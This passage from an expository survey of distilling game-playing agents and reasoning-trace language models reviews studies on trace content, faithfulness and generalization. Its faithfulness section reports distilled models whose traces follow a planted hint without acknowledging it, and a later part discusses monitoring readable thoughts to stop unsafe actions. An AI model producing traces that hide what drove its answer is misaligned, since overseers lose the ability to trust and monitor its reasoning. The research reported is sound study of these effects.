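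Pretraining on images led to much worse results than starting from random weights. A model with GPT-2's design, pretrained to predict images pixel by pixel, averaged 3.7 on the walking and running tasks. The wrong kind of pretraining can be worse than none, which fits what Li and colleagues later saw with mismatched teachers.

### Forgetting

A student with prior abilities can also lose them. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a finished chat model, on the company's internal documents, then tested the model's knowledge of those documents and its ability to follow instructions.

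| Training | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mix, then on-policy distillation from the original model | 41% | 83% |

Mixing in chat data limited the damage, but no proportion prevented it entirely. Training only a LoRA add-on did not prevent it either, and the model learned less from the documents. Using the earlier version of the model as a teacher to score the new model's answers to general chat prompts nearly repaired the damage. The pull towards the teacher that erased JustRL's gains is useful here because the goal is to recover the earlier model's behavior.

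The lab also ran a test much closer to trace distillation than the one with company documents. It fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on responses that Qwen3-32B had written itself, so the teacher and student were identical and there was nothing to learn. The model still became worse at following instructions. According to the lab, any finite batch of samples differs slightly from the distribution it came from, so each update moves the model slightly off its own policy. From then on, it is training on text from a different policy. The non-reasoning examples in DeepSeek's data may have protected R1's students from some of this decline.

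A network that starts from random weights has no pretrained abilities to lose. The ten-game Atari student could at most have forgotten how to play one game while learning the next, and Rusu and colleagues switched it to a different game after every episode.

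## Copying bare actions or written reasoning

An Atari student trains on screens, each paired with the teacher's preferences over at most eighteen joystick moves. A reasoning student trains on questions, each paired with an answer and, typically, several thousand tokens of written reasoning. The written reasoning contains more information, and students that learn from it do better on hard problems, but experiments since 2025 suggest that they use it differently from how a human reader would.

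### What a move shows and what a trace shows

A Breakout teacher's probabilities may show that moving left is best as the ball comes down and that staying put is tolerable, but not why. The teacher may be following the ball's angle, aiming at a gap in the bricks, or repeating a habit that doesn't improve its score. The student can work out some of this by comparing situations: if the preference flips whenever the ball's direction flips, then direction matters. Hundreds of hours of play contain many such comparisons. The engineers could have recorded little else except the network's internal activations, because a DQN computes Q-values from the screen in a single pass.

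A trace on a competition problem may set up an equation, try to factor it, find that this fails, try a substitution and check the result with small numbers. It therefore includes options the teacher dropped and often the grounds for dropping them. Write x for the question, z for the trace and y for the answer. Training on traces minimizes

−log π(z | x) − log π(y | x, z),

while training on answers alone minimizes

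−log π(y | x).

A final answer gives the student little information. An AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so its answer carries at most log₂ 1000 ≈ 10 bits, and a faulty method sometimes produces the right number. Training on answers alone also makes the task harder, because the student has to get from the question to a short answer in very few passes through the network, whereas a student that writes a trace can reread its intermediate results.

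A trace still records only the tokens the teacher chose, not the computation in a very large network that produced each one. In that sense, a reasoning student also copies bare actions, except that each token becomes part of the input for choosing later ones. The trace might help the student by passing on particular steps, by teaching it how to organize its work, or by giving it more tokens over which to compute. It might even help only during training, by making the network represent information it otherwise wouldn't.

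### Training without the trace

*Masked Distillation*, a paper by Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati for the 2026 ICML conference, directly tests what the trace adds. The teacher was Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode, and the student was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has an eighth as many parameters. One version of the student learned to write the full trace and the solution. Others learned to write only the solution, after reading the question and 0, 100 or 1,000 tokens of the teacher's trace. With 0 tokens, the student is like an Atari student, which sees a situation and the teacher's choice. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and Countdown, a number puzzle that requires search.

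The same group then ran a related experiment on larger models, using one model as both teacher and student (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026, *Masked Self-Distillation*). The teacher read the question and some fraction of a trace it had written earlier, while the student read only the question and answered without its reasoning mode. Through on-policy distillation, the student learned to answer as if it had already done the hidden part of the reasoning. The second task was graph colouring, which means colouring each point in a network so that no two connected points share a colour.

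| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | Graph colouring |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning, before training | 86%, about 260 tokens | 29%, about 1,500 tokens |
| With reasoning | 94%, about 2,300 tokens | 92%, about 6,000 tokens |
| After training with the whole trace hidden | 92%, about 290 tokens | 12%, about 70 tokens |

On grade-school problems the student needed almost none of the trace, though its answers were still long enough to contain some working. On graph colouring it wrote little more than a list of colours, and most were wrong. Students that had to absorb only 30% to 70% of the trace scored four to five points above their teacher on the same task, using roughly half to two-thirds as many tokens.

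Kalwar and colleagues conclude that a model can't fully absorb the reasoning for graph colouring, but their own comparison with ordinary fine-tuning complicates this. When they fine-tuned the model directly on bare solutions, it correctly coloured 88.7% of graphs like those in training, using 68 tokens. On harder graphs that needed six colours, it scored only 11.4% or 26.2%, depending on how the researchers had generated them. Fine-tuning on the last 30% of each trace plus the solution gave 52.7% and 72.1% on the same graphs. Training on solutions alone therefore taught the model to colour graphs like those it had seen, but little of what it learned carried over to harder ones. The model also lost its ability to do other tasks. On GSM8K, it kept writing until it hit the token limit and scored zero.

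The same pattern appears in question answering. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) introduced a method called REDIST and compared it with simpler kinds of training. They trained a student model, Qwen3-8B, on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, and tested it on MuSiQue and three other datasets. The simplest traces were the student's own, from questions it answered correctly. REDIST improves on these by using a second model to revise them against the supplied passages. The second model also repairs the student's failed attempts using the correct answer. A frozen copy of the student then scores each candidate by how probable it makes the correct answer, and the highest-scoring one goes into the training data.

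| Training of Qwen3-8B | MuSiQue (trained on) | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 51.6% | 50.3% | 62.3% |
| Answers only | 56.2% | 47.9% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Student's own correct traces | 42.6% | 52.1% | 51.2% | 62.7% |
| REDIST traces | 58.4% | 68.6% | 63.3% | 64.0% |

On MuSiQue, training on answers alone scored almost 14 points higher than training on the student's own traces, but it scored lower on everything else. The ranking on MuSiQue and 2Wiki was the same for all four students in the study. Part of the gap on MuSiQue may come from the data, because a student has correct traces only for questions it can already answer.

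Another test avoids this problem by keeping the texts fixed and changing only which tokens count in the loss. When only the answer tokens counted, the student still had REDIST's traces in its context during training but was not trained to write them. It scored 57.3% on MuSiQue, almost as high as with the full method, but 41.7% on 2Wiki, below the untrained model. When only the trace tokens counted, it scored 40.4% on MuSiQue and 47.8% on 2Wiki. The student needed training both in writing the steps and in drawing the answer from them.

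When the rewriting model wrote a new derivation without seeing the student's draft, the score on 2Wiki fell from 68.6% to 48.3%. This agrees with the earlier finding that a strong teacher can fail when its way of reasoning doesn't match the student's.

### Whether the steps have to be right

s1 succeeded even though nearly half of its training traces were wrong, which suggested that student models can learn from traces with errors. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this systematically in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They took 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, and altered them in various ways. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics tests.

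| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Correct traces, reasoning keywords such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| Correct traces, 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| Correct traces, all digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Correct traces, a third of the steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| Correct traces, all steps shuffled | 56.1% |
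| All steps deleted, only the written solution kept | 49.5% |

They conclude that the structure of a trace matters far more than the content of its steps. The most extreme tests support this, since shuffling every step wiped out the gain from training, while removing every keyword lowered the score by only about three points. Copying the style of the traces also did little on its own to improve accuracy. A student trained on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted used words like "wait" 45 times as often as before and wrote nine times as much, but was less accurate than it had been before this training.

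The results for digits are weaker evidence than they look. When 70% of the digits are random, a random digit is still right one time in ten, so the correct digit appears in 30% + 7% = 37% of positions and each wrong one in only 7%. The student therefore still sees the correct digit most often, and it can already do arithmetic from pretraining. The signal vanishes only when all the digits are random, and accuracy then collapses. Structure and content are also hard to separate, because a sentence such as "so that fails" becomes false when it follows the wrong step. Moderate damage of either kind also had about the same effect, with accuracy falling by 4.0 points when a third of the steps were shuffled and by 4.3 when 70% of the digits were randomized. On AIME 2024, one of the four tests, a single problem is worth 3.3 points.

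Not every part of the structure is necessary either. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) cut the middle out of each trace. Removing about 20% of all tokens this way raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model on three tests from 65.8% to 67.5%, and that of a 4-billion-parameter model from 59.0% to 60.0%. Keeping only the beginning or only the end usually lowered scores. The middle often repeats checks or follows detours, which may be why removing it did not hurt the students. Cutting one section from the middle also disrupts a trace much less than deleting steps throughout it, as Li, Cao and colleagues did.

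### Traces that describe the wrong problem

Natural-language traces are hard to grade, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used mazes in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained networks of about 380 million parameters from random weights to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always picks the one with the lowest sum g + h, where g is the number of steps from the start and h is an estimate of the steps left to the goal. Each time A* adds a cell to the list or finishes with one, it prints a line with the cell's coordinates, g and h. A program can therefore check every line of a trace the network writes.

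The researchers trained a second set of networks on traces shuffled among the mazes. Each maze kept its correct path, but the trace before that path described a search through a different maze. One pair of training sets used mazes without loops, and another used cave-like mazes.

| Traces in the training data | Loop-free mazes: same kind | Loop-free mazes: tested on caves | Caves: same kind | Caves: tested on another type of cave |
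|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.1% | – | – |
| Matching the maze | 79.9% | 0.0% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| From another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

Networks trained on irrelevant traces did as well as those trained on correct ones on loop-free mazes and far better on caves, but none of the traces they wrote was a valid search of the given maze. Reinforcement learning did not make their traces meaningful. After 140 further steps of this training, the network trained on irrelevant traces solved 99.5% of loop-free mazes, and the one trained on matching traces solved 89.6%.

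A network that writes a trace about the wrong maze can't be finding the path through the search it writes down. It may be using the extra tokens for some other computation. Accuracy fell when the researchers swapped only some of the traces and recovered when they swapped nearly all, so they infer that consistency matters more than correctness. A network can presumably learn to ignore the content of traces that are always irrelevant, but not of traces that are sometimes right. The networks with matching traces may also suffer when an early error in a long search throws off the steps that follow.

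It is less clear how far this applies to language models. Models may be able to learn paths through small mazes without a written search, whereas R1's students are given problems with no known shortcut of that kind. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results from fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the mazes, which shows that pretraining doesn't remove the effect, but they used the same task.

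*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the content of a trace can matter a great deal in mathematics. It compared traces from two pipelines that differed only in whether the model writing them could see the correct answer. The student scored 16.2 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on traces written with the answer, although those traces ended correctly. Most of the damage came from traces that stated the known answer early and then justified it. Instructing the trace-writing model to derive the result first recovered about two-thirds of the loss. The student already scored 95.2% before training, and it scored 95.1% after training on traces written without the answer, so the experiment measured how much bad traces harm a student but provides little evidence of how much good ones help.

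Seeing the answer need not spoil a trace. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a 7-billion-parameter teacher to write explanations with the solution in front of it. Its reward was, in outline,

(how probable the explanation makes the solution for a student) − λ · KL(teacher‖student).

The divergence compares the teacher's probabilities for the explanation's tokens, with the solution in view, to the student's probabilities without it. A teacher that only states the answer makes the solution very probable, but it receives a large penalty because the student gave that token a low probability. A 7-billion-parameter student averaged 49.5% across three tests after training on these explanations, and 46.6% after training on the same number of processed traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The harm in the 2026 experiment therefore seems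 to come from steps that make sense only to someone who knows the answer, which a student can copy but can't use on a new problem.

The maze and mathematics results are compatible if students need a trace they can produce themselves at test time. A network can always write an irrelevant search in the usual format, but it would have to guess if a proof began by stating a result it hadn't found yet.

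### Trace length and human difficulty

People take longer over harder problems, and a model trained by reinforcement learning tends to write longer traces for problems that take people longer. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, studied whether this link remains after distillation. They tested fourteen models: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, R1's six students, and six instruction-tuned models matching the students in family and size. The tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms and other logic problems, and everyday causal judgements. For each model, they correlated the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote on a problem with the logarithm of the time people took.

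The correlation averaged 0.64 for R1 and 0.34 for its students. The six instruction-tuned models reached 0.53 and DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.56, so the students matched people less well than comparable models not trained on R1's traces. The students wrote about as much as R1 overall, but distributed that length differently across problems.

Hu and colleagues read this as mimicry: the students copied R1's wordiness but not its sense of when a problem deserves it. They add that each student seems to multiply its base model's output by a fixed factor of about 2.44, whatever the problem's difficulty. These two claims don't fit together. If a student wrote exactly 2.44 times as much on every problem, then

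log(2.44 · C) = log C + 0.89,

where C is the base model's token count. Adding a constant leaves a correlation unchanged, so the student would match human times exactly as well as its base model. The factor comes from a line fitted to six pairs of model averages, and it can only hold on average. The drop from 0.53 to 0.34 means that the students' lengths changed unevenly from problem to problem.

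The students' average accuracy was 90.0%, against 85.7% for the instruction-tuned models, and on syllogisms it was 96.4% against 83.9%, so the drop does not show that they reason worse. On arithmetic both groups scored around 98%, so a badly proportioned trace there wastes tokens without lowering accuracy. The comparison also counts only the reasoning for students but the whole response for instruction-tuned models. Models without R1's kind of training reached 0.53 and 0.56, so matching human difficulty can't depend on reinforcement learning for reasoning, contrary to what the study suggests.

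Researchers also disagree about whether trace length measures effort. In the maze experiments, the length of a network's trace tracked the length of the A* search almost perfectly on familiar mazes (a rank correlation of 0.98) but not on unfamiliar ones (0.02). A similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar problems could explain the students' result, since their training data was largely mathematics and code, while the test included syllogisms and short stories about cause and effect.

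### Whether the trace reports the reasoning

A trace is faithful if it reports the considerations that led to the answer. Faithfulness differs from influence, which means that the answer depends on the trace. The networks that learned from irrelevant maze traces are an extreme case of unfaithfulness, because they found correct paths while their traces described a search that could not have led to those paths. Even when networks learned from matching traces, only 51.8% of their correct paths on the hardest mazes came with a valid trace.

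In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured the influence of language models' traces separately from their faithfulness. They asked models multiple-choice questions about common sense, law-school logic and science, and recorded the answer each model favoured before and after writing its trace. Three of R1's students changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for two models trained by reinforcement learning, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. The students often corrected an initial mistake, and their confidence in the final answer tended to jump near the end of the trace.

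That makes the students' traces influential. It may also mean that the students are bad at answering without a trace, since most of their fine-tuning examples contained one. They did start out much less certain than the other models.

To test faithfulness, the researchers planted a hint in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular option. When a model switched to that option, they checked whether its trace acknowledged the hint as the reason. The reinforcement-learned models were usually confident in the suggested answer from the first line of the trace. In two of R1's smaller students, confidence often rose step by step over a trace that never acknowledged the hint. A reader would find this unfaithfulness hard to spot, because the trace does guide the student to the answer and the argument builds towards its conclusion.

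These measurements show that distilled students depend on their traces more than other models do, but that the traces can still be incomplete. They don't show whether students are less faithful than their teacher, R1, because Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test it.

The student does seem to learn some of the teacher's way of using a trace. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) gave a teacher and a student the same traces and ranked the sentences by how much attention each model gave them. Distillation raised the correlation between the two rankings from 0.70 to 0.78 in one comparison and from 0.67 to 0.71 in another. But most of the agreement existed before distillation, as one would expect, since the student could already read mathematics.

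Faithfulness also matters in practice when the answer should come from a document. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model questions about scientific papers, then edited the one fact that determined the answer and asked again. They call it bypass when a model answers the original question correctly and gives the same answer after the edit has made it wrong. They also measured how many of the claims in a response were supported by the source paper.

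| Training | Accuracy, original paper | Accuracy, edited paper | Bypass | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 69.8% |
| Answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 67.5% |
| Teacher's traces, filtered for correct answers | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 64.2% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 57.0% |

Each richer form of supervision made the student slightly more accurate and less responsive to the evidence. Copying the teacher's reasoning reduced this responsiveness more than copying its answers did. On-policy distillation added about 5 points of bypass where the student had a weak prior preference for the original answer and about 20 points where the preference was strong. Training apparently made the model better at reaching answers it already favored, which fits the view that much of distillation is elicitation.

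The effect is avoidable. Accuracy on the original papers rose to 60.6%, bypass fell to 14.8% and 76.0% of claims had support when the teacher, but not the student, received the decisive passage during on-policy distillation. A student can learn to rely on evidence if the teacher's probabilities clearly depend on it. If the document and the student's prior always favour the same answer, the loss doesn't distinguish between relying on the document and relying on the prior.

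### Readable thoughts in a small agent

All these language models combine readable reasoning with large-scale pretraining, which makes it hard to tell how much either contributes. *Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023) separated the two by training a small agent from random weights in BabyAI, a simulated grid of nine rooms with locked doors, keys, balls and boxes. The agent sees only the cells in front of it and follows written instructions, for example to find one object and put it next to another.

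The teacher was a hand-written solver that can complete any BabyAI mission. Fixed rules translated its internal state at each step into a short sentence, such as "open red door to explore". The training data held a million trajectories of observations, thoughts and actions. One part of the agent learned to write the thought and another learned to choose the action after reading it. With m for the mission, o for the observations so far and h for the earlier thoughts, the loss at each step was

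−2 · log π(thought | m, o, h) − log π(action | m, o, thought).

This is the trace-distillation loss from above, applied at every move with a weight of 2 on the reasoning. The part of the agent that chooses actions took the solver's thoughts as input early in training, but only the agent's own thoughts by the end.

The agent learned faster than one that copied actions alone, and it ended with a higher success rate. Its lead grew as the test missions became less like the training missions. It also beat a control that had nearly the same architecture and number of parameters but passed numbers instead of sentences between its two parts, so the gain did not come from size. Because the agent's thoughts showed what it was about to do, Hu and Clune could stop nearly all unsafe actions before it took them.

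Legible reasoning therefore requires a teacher that supplies thoughts and a loss that rewards writing them, but not a large language model. In BabyAI, the solver's thoughts were also faithful by construction, because the rules derived them from the same state that produced its actions. R1's thoughts have no such guarantee. A game-playing DQN has no comparable state to translate into thoughts, so its student would need a second source of thoughts to learn this way.

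Unlike the maze study, the experiment had no agent trained on thoughts from other missions, so it's unclear whether the meaning of the thoughts mattered. Work on robots gives a partial answer. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) trained robot policies built on pretrained vision-language models to write down subtasks and object positions before each movement. This improved performance, but giving the policy the same amount of room filled with empty "thinking tokens" did not, so extra computation alone can't explain the gain.

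The researchers also randomly left the reasoning out of some training examples, then had the policy act without writing any. On a simulated benchmark, it succeeded around 90% of the time, about as often as the policy that reasoned before every movement. On real robots, writing the reasoning still worked best. But policies that trained on reasoning without writing it when they acted clearly beat policies that had never trained on it, and ran about three times as fast as those that wrote it. For these robots, much of the benefit came from learning to produce the reasoning during training. A policy that stops writing it keeps most of that benefit but leaves no text to inspect.

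## Closed games and open-ended tasks

An Atari student works in a closed setting. The rules never change, it always chooses among the same few moves, and a single score measures how well it plays. The ten-game student faced ten such settings. In studies of generalization, the test levels also come from the same generator as the training levels. For example, a program may build mazes from numbered random seeds, and researchers train on some seeds and test on others. The walls and the goal change position from maze to maze, but walls still block the way and reaching the goal still earns the reward.

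A language model also has a fixed action set, since it always picks from the same vocabulary, but people can ask it for anything. No task generator produces both geometry problems and requests for a letter to a landlord, and people don't agree on how to score the letter.

The difference matters because the distillation loss compares student and teacher only in recorded situations, so two students with the same training loss can behave quite differently in other situations. A game student's other situations are mostly levels of the same kind, while those of a language model fine-tuned on mathematics traces include medical questions, jokes and requests for help with a crime. The language model's behaviour there depends on the pretrained prior and on side effects of training, which can include unwanted traits.

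### A guarantee for unseen levels

Earlier experiments had shown that a student distilled from a game-playing agent sometimes outscores its teacher on unseen levels, though it was unclear why. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) proved a lower bound on such a student's performance.

The main example is a simulated robot arm that must move its hand to a goal. In training, the arm's shoulder sits at one of four points on a circle around the goal, at 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In the test, it can sit anywhere on the circle. Rotating the whole scene does not change which joint movements bring the hand to the goal, so a student that ignored rotation would do as well in the test as in training.

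The proof assumes a symmetry of this kind. Let G be the group of all transformations that can turn a training situation into a test situation (here, every rotation), and let B be the smaller group that the training data covers (the four quarter turns). The best policy π* has to choose the same action before and after any transformation g in G:

π*(g·s) = π*(s).

The coverage measure κ (kappa) is the distance from the worst-covered transformation in G to the nearest one in B:

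κ = max over g in G of [ min over b in B of ‖g − b‖ ].

For two rotations that differ by an angle α, this distance is 2 · sin(α/2). With four shoulder positions, no test position is more than 45 degrees from a training position, so κ is about 0.77. With eight positions κ is about 0.39, and with two it is about 1.41.

Weltevrede and colleagues then considered an ensemble of N students, which start from different random weights, learn from the same data and have their outputs averaged. With probability at least 1 − ε, the ensemble's test score falls short of the best possible score by at most

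M · [ κ · C₁ + C₂(ε) / √N ].

M depends on how much small changes in the student's actions can affect its later situations and rewards. C₁ and C₂ depend on the network design and the training data, among other things. The limit therefore tightens when the data cover more of the symmetry and when the ensemble grows.

The argument has three steps. First, a student's lost reward depends on how far its actions are from the best ones in the situations the best policy visits. Second, an infinitely large ensemble trained on all of B treats transformed situations almost alike, with an error proportional to κ. Third, an ensemble of N members approximates the infinite one with an error that shrinks as 1/√N.

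The theorem also requires infinitely wide networks, smooth rewards and a teacher that plays perfectly on the training levels, although the teacher may be arbitrarily bad elsewhere. Its limit on the loss could also be too loose to be useful in practice. The researchers therefore tested ordinary networks on the robot arm.

| Shoulder positions in training | Networks in the ensemble | κ | Training score | Test score |
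|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

Both predictions held. Going from four positions to eight helped a single network more than averaging a hundred networks did.

Training data can cover more situations without new levels. In a second version of the task, each of the four training levels also had its own starting pose for the arm. A student that saw only the teacher's ordinary runs scored 0.39 in the test. Adding runs that completed the quarter-turn symmetry raised this to 0.48, and instead adding runs from random poses in the same four levels raised it to 0.49. Random variety worked as well as variety designed around the symmetry, though both students still scored far below the 1.1 or so they reached in training.

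The advice also held in Four Rooms, a grid world with no obvious symmetry, where the teacher scored 0.92 on training levels and 0.74 on test levels. The researchers had a separate agent explore at the start of each episode, then recorded the teacher playing on from where that agent stopped. Ten students distilled on these recordings clearly beat the teacher on test levels. The whole process used about 12% more environment steps than the teacher's training alone.

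Variety can also hurt a student that copies recorded actions. One data set in Four Rooms mixed the teacher's runs with runs by the exploring agent, which ignores rewards. This helped students that learned the teacher's probabilities for each situation, because the teacher supplied a sensible target even in situations the explorer had reached. Students that imitated the recorded moves did considerably worse on it, since half of the runs came from an agent that wasn't trying to reach the goal.

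### Which advice survives without a symmetry

The symmetry assumption has no counterpart for open-ended requests. A few transformations of a prompt leave the right answer unchanged, such as renaming the variables in an equation or paraphrasing a question, but no such transformation turns an algebra problem into a request for advice about a divorce. Without a group that connects training requests to test requests, κ is undefined, and nobody can calculate how much of the space a set of traces covers. The assumption of a perfect teacher also fails wherever people disagree about what a perfect answer is.

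Covering more situations still makes sense, because the gains from random starting poses and in Four Rooms didn't depend on an exact symmetry. For trace distillation, the mixed data set adds the condition that extra prompts help only if a good teacher answers them, because R1's students copied recorded tokens.

Ensembles are harder to transfer because running ten large language models to answer one question takes a lot of compute. *Bridging SFT and RL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied the teachers instead. When the student failed a question on every attempt, it learned from a trace by a randomly chosen teacher, with DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen3 model supplying traces. The paper describes each trace as the sum of the ideal trace, an error common to all language models, and an error specific to that teacher. If the teacher-specific errors are independent, averaging over m teachers divides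 their expected squared size by m but leaves the common error unchanged.

This is a loose analogy, because the average of two proofs is not a proof, and a student that samples from two teachers may just learn the quirks of both. Zhu and colleagues report an average gain of 13.3% on tasks outside the training distribution, compared with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. But they also changed the reinforcement learning, so the gain can't be credited to the extra teacher alone.

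### The claim that fine-tuning memorizes

Trace distillation is supervised fine-tuning, and the influential paper *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) concluded that fine-tuning produces models that cope badly with anything new. The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, then tested it with one rule changed in each. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street-navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt stated the rule each time.

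The researchers fine-tuned the model briefly on each task, then trained it further with either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of card games solved, or of single navigation steps taken correctly, under the changed rule.

| Task | Starting point | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
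| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Fine-tuning made the model worse in all four cases, and reinforcement learning made it better. The same happened when the images changed, for instance when a model trained on routes in New York was tested in other cities.

However, the two training methods in the experiment also differed in other ways. The fine-tuning data contained expert answers without reasoning traces, whereas the reinforcement learner could try again after a checking program rejected its answer. In the text version of the card game, reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule by 6.0 points with ten attempts, but by only 0.5 with one. Reinforcement learning also failed completely without the initial fine-tuning, because the model's answers were too disorganized to grade.

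Chu and colleagues also fine-tuned on data that included mistakes and the checker's messages. Performance under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that fine-tuning itself was the cause. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) repeats that conclusion. But all of this data came from a single rule, so the model could fit the data without using the part of the prompt that stated the rule.

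*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) followed up this explanation using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A Qwen model fine-tuned on bare moves solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, but none when the prompt renamed the four moves. In a further test, the prompt asked for the new names but only the old ones were accepted. The model solved 93%, so it could still play Sokoban but no longer followed the instructions.

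They tried two remedies. They varied the prompts by using four random words as names for the moves in each example. They also added reasoning traces from a Qwen3 model trained by reinforcement learning on the same task, keeping only the correct traces.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Sokoban, as trained | Moves renamed as digits | Larger grid, two boxes | Cards, with Chu's rule change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
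| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 6% |
| Answers, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 7% |
| Traces | 100% | 80% | 28% | 86% |
| Traces, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 40% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% | 80% |

Lin and colleagues attribute most of the apparent memorization to unvarying prompts. This explanation fits the results for renamed moves, but not those for the rule change that Chu and colleagues had used. Under that rule, varied prompts hardly helped, while traces raised success from 6% to 86%. The face cards take values the model did not see in training, so it has to do new arithmetic as well as read the prompt.

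The reinforcement-learning results may understate what the method can do. Even on ordinary Sokoban puzzles, a Llama model trained this way solved only 43%. The researchers also chose each model's best checkpoint by its average over these same tests. And since the traces came from a teacher trained with reinforcement learning, the results show that students can inherit some of its generality, not that reinforcement learning was unnecessary.

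### From mathematics to other subjects

Sokoban and the card game are closed, so these experiments only test small departures from a known set of rules. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, measured transfer between subjects in more than 20 open reasoning models by dividing each model's relative gain on other tasks by its relative gain in mathematics. Models trained by reinforcement learning scored higher than fine-tuned ones, but the models also differed in starting weights and training data. The ratio is also unstable. One of the researchers' own fine-tuned models scored 741, mainly because it had barely improved at mathematics.

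In a more informative, controlled experiment, they trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics, using either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on correct traces from Qwen3-32B. The fine-tuned model did nearly as well in mathematics as the one trained by reinforcement learning, but got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics traces from the same teacher. After one pass through the data, they too found little transfer. They continued for eight passes, and performance on other subjects, which had fallen at first, rose above its starting level. The student's answers grew very long while performance was down and became shorter as performance recovered.

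| Test | Huan: before | Huan: traces | Huan: reinforcement learning | Ren: before | Ren: traces, eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% | 14.7% | 66.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% | 44.1% | 63.3% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% | 55.1% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% | 64.2% | 68.9% |
| Spotting made-up information | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% | 54.7% | 72.8% |

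The two groups used different mathematics questions and graded them differently, as the unequal scores before training show. Still, the contrast in the last row is too large to be explained by a difference in knowledge. The test asks for yes-or-no judgements, so 2.3% is far below the score expected from guessing. The student probably failed to give answers that the grader could read. Some of the apparent loss of ability in these comparisons may therefore be a loss of correct formatting, which longer training can restore.

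Transfer also depended on the data and the student model. Training on short human-written solutions of uneven quality lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's programming score to 20.4%. Training on traces from Countdown, a number puzzle, raised the same model's AIME score to 41.7% and its science score to 53.0%, although Countdown is as closed as any Atari game and involves no science. The model seems to have learned to search, check and backtrack, and to have applied these skills to knowledge from its pretraining. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the mathematics traces gained little or nothing and kept writing overlong answers.

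For a fixed number of training steps, repeating fewer traces sometimes worked better than covering more questions. With small batches, eight passes through 2,500 traces gave 59.9% on the science test, against 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. Eight passes through the full 20,000 scored higher, at 63.3%, but took eight times as much computing. A student model apparently needs to train on long traces repeatedly before it can use them on other problems.

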